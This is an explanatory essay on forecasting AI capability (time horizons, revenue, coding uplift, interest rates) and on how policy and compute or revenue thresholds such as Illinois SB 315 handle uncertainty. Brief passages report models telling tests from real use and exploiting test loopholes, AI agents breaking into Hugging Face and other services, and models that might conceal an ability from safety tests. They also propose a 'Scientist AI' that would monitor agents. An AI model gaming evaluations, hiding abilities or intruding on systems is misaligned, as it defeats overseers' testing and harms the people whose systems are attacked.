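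METR has since added harder tasks and published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement. In one task requiring judgement, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

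A model's time horizon therefore depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected work inside AI companies. By these ratios, a model with a horizon of 16 hours on METR's earlier tasks would have a horizon of about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks, but only five to eight hours on a company's ordinary work.

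OpenAI's figures for its own research look even less impressive. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours. Success also depended on the type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

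Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do on real research tasks. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is a strong objection to treating a benchmark horizon as a description of someone's job, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since OpenAI also reports that success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Data like these are more relevant to forecasting research ability than sales or METR's older tasks, though outsiders would need to check how OpenAI judged success.

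The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit of this kind, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that growth sped up after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. A later estimate of 14 points a year suggests that the pace has since been steady.

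But the index mostly covers models that the public can use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit one jump followed by normal progress, while Anthropic's unreleased models suggest a lasting acceleration. Forecasters also can't tell from the index what a model with a score of 180 would be able to do unless someone connects the scale to an event in the world.

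### Revenue as a measuring stick

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to make this connection partly through revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

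Their revenue method starts from the observation that the leading developer's revenue run rate has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch index. They guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, work out what index score this implies, and estimate when models will reach that score.

Suppose the leading developer has a run rate of $70 billion and a forecaster guesses that an automated coder would bring in $700 billion. That tenfold increase corresponds to 15 more points, or about a year at the recent pace. If the right figure were $7 trillion, the forecast would be only one year too early, because the assumed growth is so fast. An error in the growth rate can matter just as much, since at threefold growth a year the first tenfold increase would take about two years instead of one.

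Recent figures provide a rough check on the rule. The index rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 12 points in the nine months from December 2025 to September 2026, assuming a steady rise. For a 12-point rise, the rule predicts that revenue would grow by a factor of 6.3. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by a factor of about 4.7, from $29 billion to $135 billion.

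The comparison is rough because the later total combines a September figure for OpenAI, from unnamed sources, with a July figure for Anthropic. The rule also describes one leading developer, not two companies combined. OpenAI's run rate grew about 3.5 times and Anthropic's about seven times, so the rule looks much too generous for OpenAI and about right for Anthropic.

Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold annually for several years, but the AI Futures Project expected some slowing and used a current growth rate of five to seven times a year. That rate implies growth of 3.3 to 4.3 times over nine months, slightly less than the two companies achieved together. The project also acknowledges that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. A commenter on the project's blog objected that much of 2026's revenue came from trial projects and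 from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Another noted that competition could keep revenue low however capable the models became.

The group gives the most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes an AI company's software engineers. The group finds it easier to estimate the uplift from an automated coder than the revenue or time horizon that would accompany one. It also thinks uplift follows an exponential trend more closely than time horizons do. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, and thought the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months. He put the uplift from an automated coder at about 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

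Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The methods also share assumptions about how quickly capability grows. As with the related successes in the Bayesian example, a forecaster shouldn't count the three results as independent evidence.

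### What would interest rates reveal?

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations about the future might be more accurate than a panel's. *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis), a 2023 paper by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would reflect it.

Their argument covers both good and bad outcomes. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. If fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, interest rates rise.

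In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus expected growth plus the yearly risk of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10%, Nadella's benchmark, the rate would be 11%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below 8%, and Chow and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years.

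In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, that means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. It would be odd for better AI to make investors think AI mattered less, so they may have expected even better models, or other news may have moved the bonds.

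The link between AI and interest rates may also be weaker than the argument requires. Someone who expects AI to enrich its owners but take her job has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Companies borrowing to build data centres push rates up, even if their lenders expect nothing more than strong chatbot sales. So a rise in rates would be hard to interpret, but persistently low rates are fairly good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth.

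Low rates are much weaker evidence that investors are right, because bond traders can know little about models that companies keep private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so almost no investors have seen it and bond prices can't reflect it.

### Dates for what?

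In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complains that people who compare AI timelines are often talking about different events. The dates below span almost 90 years.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
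| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
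| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The two wordings in the 2023 survey produced medians 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 and 2037.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, also asks two questions about AGI. The weaker question requires one system to pass a Turing test, do well on school-style exams and play an old video game. The stronger one requires the system to pass a longer Turing test and harder exams and to assemble a complicated model car, so the extra four years in its forecast may have as much to do with robots as with thinking. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

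The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Differences in definition can't explain every disagreement. The AI Futures Project describes the AI in the table's second row as able to at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That standard is, if anything, harder to meet than the institute's, but the project's date is about twenty years earlier. Part of the gap arises because the project assumes no deliberate slowdown, while the institute's panel could allow for laws and pauses. The panel also answered before METR's November report. Most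 of the remaining gap must be real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

People who read the same report disagree. Mowshowitz thinks the report is a good reason to expect AI sooner, but he puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Which forecasts have done better?

*AI 2027* is a useful test because it forecast both capability and revenue. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. But according to a discussion on Second Thoughts, the group's own grading put AI's uplift to research at only 17% of the prediction, compared with 80% for the leading companies' revenue. In a reply, an apparent co-author of the scenario wrote that revenue has since overtaken the forecast.

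The revenue forecast was clearly more accurate at that point than the uplift forecast. But uplift is hard to measure, and its forecast scored poorly partly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began.

But in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

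The group had made the opposite correction a year earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because the group had become less confident that AI would speed up research before then. If METR is right, that loss of confidence was a mistake. But METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and outsiders can't examine most of its evidence. A forecaster should probably move toward earlier dates, but by less than if the evidence were public.

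Other forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached less than half of that. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert substantially underestimated progress on benchmarks.

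Companies have misjudged revenue too, even with access to their own accounts. The French site Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew in the first quarter at a rate equivalent to about 80-fold a year.

This record is too short to show that either kind of forecast is better in general. *AI 2027* forecast revenue more accurately than uplift, but that is one scenario by one group, and the revenue forecast in Anthropic's own plan was badly wrong. A forecaster can predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about what they will mean at work, as Patel was about Gemini 3. A correct revenue forecast can also be a poor guide to capability, because sales can grow while the model hardly improves.

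## How should policy weigh present usefulness against long-run capability?

Governments have to make decisions about AI while forecasters still disagree by decades about when AI will match people. Some advisers want governments to focus on using existing tools well, while others want them to prepare for systems that don't exist yet.

### Putting present tools first

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think the pursuit of AGI makes worse:

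- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word without sharing a goal.
- Bad science: vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute.
- Presumed neutrality: researchers treat choices about which abilities matter as purely technical.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers adopt.
- Generality debt: developers put off deciding what a system is for, because it is supposed to do everything.
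- Normalised exclusion: experts in other fields, and the people whom AI affects, have little say in its goals.

Generality debt, which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for, matters most for usefulness. A hospital that orders a program to find fractures can specify which X-rays it must read and how many mistakes are acceptable. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is meant to do any task, so it is hard to test whether the system works.

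Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal with many specific ones and divide computing power more evenly among them. They don't want profit to be the goal either, and they criticise OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. They can't rule out that better definitions of AGI could avoid the traps, but they doubt that careful wording would stop people from attaching utopian hopes or dystopian fears to the term.

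One of their examples also counts against favouring present tools too strongly. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while industry bet heavily on expert systems, which were the useful AI tools of the 1980s. A government that funded only what was already useful would have neglected deep learning too.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu made a similar argument about national strategy in August 2025. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI was alienating the public and making America miss chances to use existing technology. They thought the country could fall behind China, which was much less concerned with surpassing human intelligence.

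The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work supports this worry. He argues that countries gain power from a major technology less by inventing it than by spreading it through the whole economy, which requires many ordinary engineers. In his account, Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine tools across many industries.

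China's AI Plus programme, which its State Council set out in August 2025, is a diffusion strategy of this kind. It aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A month later, Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reported two analysts' argument that the United States needed to emphasise practical applications to win the AI race.

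The contrast between China and the United States is easy to exaggerate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the head of Alibaba calls AGI the company's primary objective. The American companies that pursue AGI also make some of the world's most popular chatbots.

Whether diffusion is the right priority depends on how powerful AI will become. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over many human tasks but leave the basic economic and political order intact. If that is right, Ding's theory should apply to AI much as it did to machine tools. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could disarm its rivals, so a country that led in adoption but came second in capability would still lose. The "extinction doctrine" holds that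 people would lose control of such AI whichever country built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, want governments to help it spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that regulation can help. A 2000 US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online business, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to rapid growth in their use. But governments can also adopt tools too quickly. New York City, apparently without enough testing, released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

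Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience to misuse and accidents, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which restricts who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on releasing models for public download. They think nonproliferation is brittle because many organisations already know how to build capable models, and one leak or cheaper training method could defeat it.

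The history of computer security also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars of damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and paid people to report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan concede, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that this transition was painful and that earlier government help might have reduced the damage. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience so far.

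### Preparing before the economy shows the need

Slow diffusion is a reason to expect gradual economic change, but it is less reassuring about misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system for its own computers, but a criminal could use the same system to attack the hospital immediately.

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also discusses incidents involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and an Australian government health portal. The agents did not need to be AGI to cause serious harm, and growth or productivity figures would not have helped anyone predict it.

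Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

Better testing would help, but testing is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, says that tests often fail to predict real-world performance when test conditions differ from real ones.

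Even with good evidence, a government can't respond quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Their argument assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, but no particular arrival date.

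A law can take a long time to have its full effect, even after it is enacted. Illinois enacted SB 315, a law on advanced AI, in 2026, but its requirement for independent audits begins about 18 months later, in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold over those 18 months.

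### What do actual rules measure?

The main legal rules for advanced models apply above a threshold of computing power, sometimes combined with a revenue threshold. AI companies' own safety frameworks base their requirements on dangerous capabilities. Both can apply before AI has changed employment or economic growth.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, and its criteria include how many people and businesses use the model. The Act therefore treats usefulness as a sign of how far a fault could spread. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that one fault in a popular model can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once.

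The computing power used to train a model is a convenient measure for regulators because developers know it before release, and more training has generally produced more capable models. But developers can now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. This doesn't count toward a training threshold, so a small model that runs for a long time could be more dangerous than a large one that answers immediately.

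A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed Illinois's threshold of 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will probably be well behind the best models of their time.

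Training cost is no more stable a measure. California's SB 1047, which Winter and Bullock discuss, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and so understates the full cost, but it shows how a developer could fall below such a limit. New York's law nevertheless sets a threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

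Most requirements in Illinois' frontier AI law apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these companies must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, which no other US law had required of AI developers.

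The revenue test spares small companies the cost of audits, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus points out that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI, and they aren't dangerous AI either. Amadori and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that says superintelligence will be its only product. Conversely, a laboratory like this could train an extremely capable model before it had any customers. In Illinois, it would have some duties as a "frontier developer" but wouldn't need the annual audit.

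The test also uses the previous year's sales, so a company that first passed $500 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028, even if its model became dangerous before then.

Capability thresholds come closest to measuring what matters. Under a typical company framework, if tests suggest that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices in this way. They did not have to wait for an attack or for the models to become profitable.

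But the company usually chooses the risks, the thresholds and the tests. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define capability thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. Evidence that the frameworks reduce harm is still limited. State laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but a company could comply fully with a framework whose thresholds are too high.

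| Rule | What triggers it | Harmful system it could miss | Harmless, valuable system it could burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | A small model that becomes dangerous when it computes for longer | A large, outdated model that people use for translation |
| Main duties in Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in revenue | A powerful model from a laboratory with no products | A rich company's large but unremarkable chatbot |
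| Companies' safety frameworks | Test results for listed dangerous capabilities | A model that conceals an ability, or causes a kind of harm that isn't listed | A medical research model that testers wrongly judge dangerous |

AlphaFold would fall outside both sets of legal duties, despite its value and its owner's enormous revenue, because it is narrow and took far less computing power to train. That seems right, since the laws use revenue to identify the companies that should bear the heaviest burdens and computing power to identify the models that deserve attention.

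Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count, because it can update a definition much faster than a legislature can. They accept that this gives unelected officials considerable power over an important technology, and they would limit that power through narrow mandates and political oversight.

### Could we build tools instead?

Some people hope to avoid choosing between usefulness and safety by building AI that is useful but lacks the properties that make AGI dangerous. They disagree about which property to leave out.

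Marcus thinks AGI could change the world, but he wants the industry to concentrate for now on specialised tools for science, medicine, technology and education rather than on general-purpose models. He cites Waymo and Google DeepMind as good examples of this approach. To show that general-purpose models have disappointed, he points to a 2025 study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots found little or no return. But a pilot can fail because the company hasn't reorganised its work, and AI revenue has grown several times over since he wrote. His argument is stronger where a specialised tool is easier to test, as with the program for finding fractures.

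In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose removing agency, the pursuit of goals through actions, from AI. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations, answer questions, and estimate its own uncertainty, but would not act in the world. It could help researchers in many fields, so it would not be narrow.

Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He proposes that developers build tools that lack at least one of these traits. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a Scientist AI would be general but not autonomous, so he could accept both. He wants governments to enforce this with limits on computing power and strict legal liability for the riskiest systems.

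The main objection is that customers will pay for autonomy. Suppose a tool writes instant replies to insurance claims, but an employee needs ten minutes to check each one, so she can handle six an hour. If an agent could safely settle nine out of ten claims by itself, she would only have to check the tenth, and together they could handle 60 an hour. An insurer would pay a lot for that, so a company that sold only the tool would probably lose customers to one that sold the agent.

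Developers can also easily turn a tool into an agent. They can ask a question-answering model what to do next, have ordinary software carry out the answer, report the result to the model and ask again. Restricting generality has a similar problem, since Drexler's collection of narrow services could have general capabilities even if no single service did. A government would therefore have to regulate how people combine and use models as well as how developers train them.

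This objection shows that tools won't prevail over agents without intervention, but governments do restrict some profitable products. Liability could also change the insurer's calculation. If the seller had to pay for every claim its agent settled wrongly, autonomy would cost more, and a tool with a human checker might be cheaper until agents became reliable. Limits on computing power would be harder to enforce, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give against nonproliferation.

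Part of Bengio's proposal would still apply if most customers chose agents. He and his colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate whether an agent's planned action was likely to cause harm and, if so, block it. Customers who wanted autonomy would then have a reason to buy the Scientist AI too, although nobody has yet shown that it could reliably oversee agents more capable than today's.

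### Two ways to be wrong

A government can err by acting early on a capability that never matures, or by waiting for economic proof that comes too late. Winter and Bullock give a small example of the first error, a 1992 US law on home taping, most of which the personal computer made obsolete almost immediately. Strict early rules on AI could also deprive people of useful tools for years, because governments rarely repeal regulatory systems.

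The second error is easy to make when growth is exponential. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off, but it continued at about 25% a year. Delays also add up. If economic evidence appeared two years after a dangerous capability and the government then needed three years to build its institutions, people would be unprotected for five years.

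The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units. "Prepare" means gathering information, hiring experts and strengthening defences without restricting development.

| Policy | Cost if capability stalls | Cost if it matures | Expected cost at a 20% chance that it matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict development now | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| Prepare now | 2 | 300 | 61.6 |
| Wait for economic proof | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |

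If restricting and waiting were the only options, the choice would depend on whether the capability had more than about an 11% chance of maturing. Forecasters can easily disagree about that. Preparing has the lowest expected loss at any probability between about 0.3% and 49%, so people with very different forecasts could agree on it.

This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophes. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. They would also question the figure of 200 for restriction, since concentrating AI in a few companies could make a failure worse. If restriction didn't reduce the harm, preparing would be the better policy at any probability of catastrophe.

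The result depends on how well preparation works. If preparation reduced the cost of a mature capability from 1,000 to just 950, it would be the best policy only between about 4% and 12%. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, because even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it. But a large budget doesn't help if an agency can't hire competent people, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US federal government is good at the coordination that resilience requires.

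Some measures would be useful whether or not AI becomes much more capable. Better computer security in hospitals, schools and power grids would protect against human attackers as well as AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had used AI to design them. Officials who understand AI could buy better tools for public services now and write better rules later. Reports of serious incidents would help people find faults in ordinary products and notice early signs of worse dangers.

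Other measures would guard against possible dangers at little cost. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress reached a plateau. But they estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email each every few months. Protecting employees who report dangers would also cost little, though outside audits would cost somewhat more.

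Encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download would spread useful tools and help defenders if AI develops like earlier technologies. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously recommend such measures for now, with governments ready to change course. A government could stop encouraging new releases, but it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.
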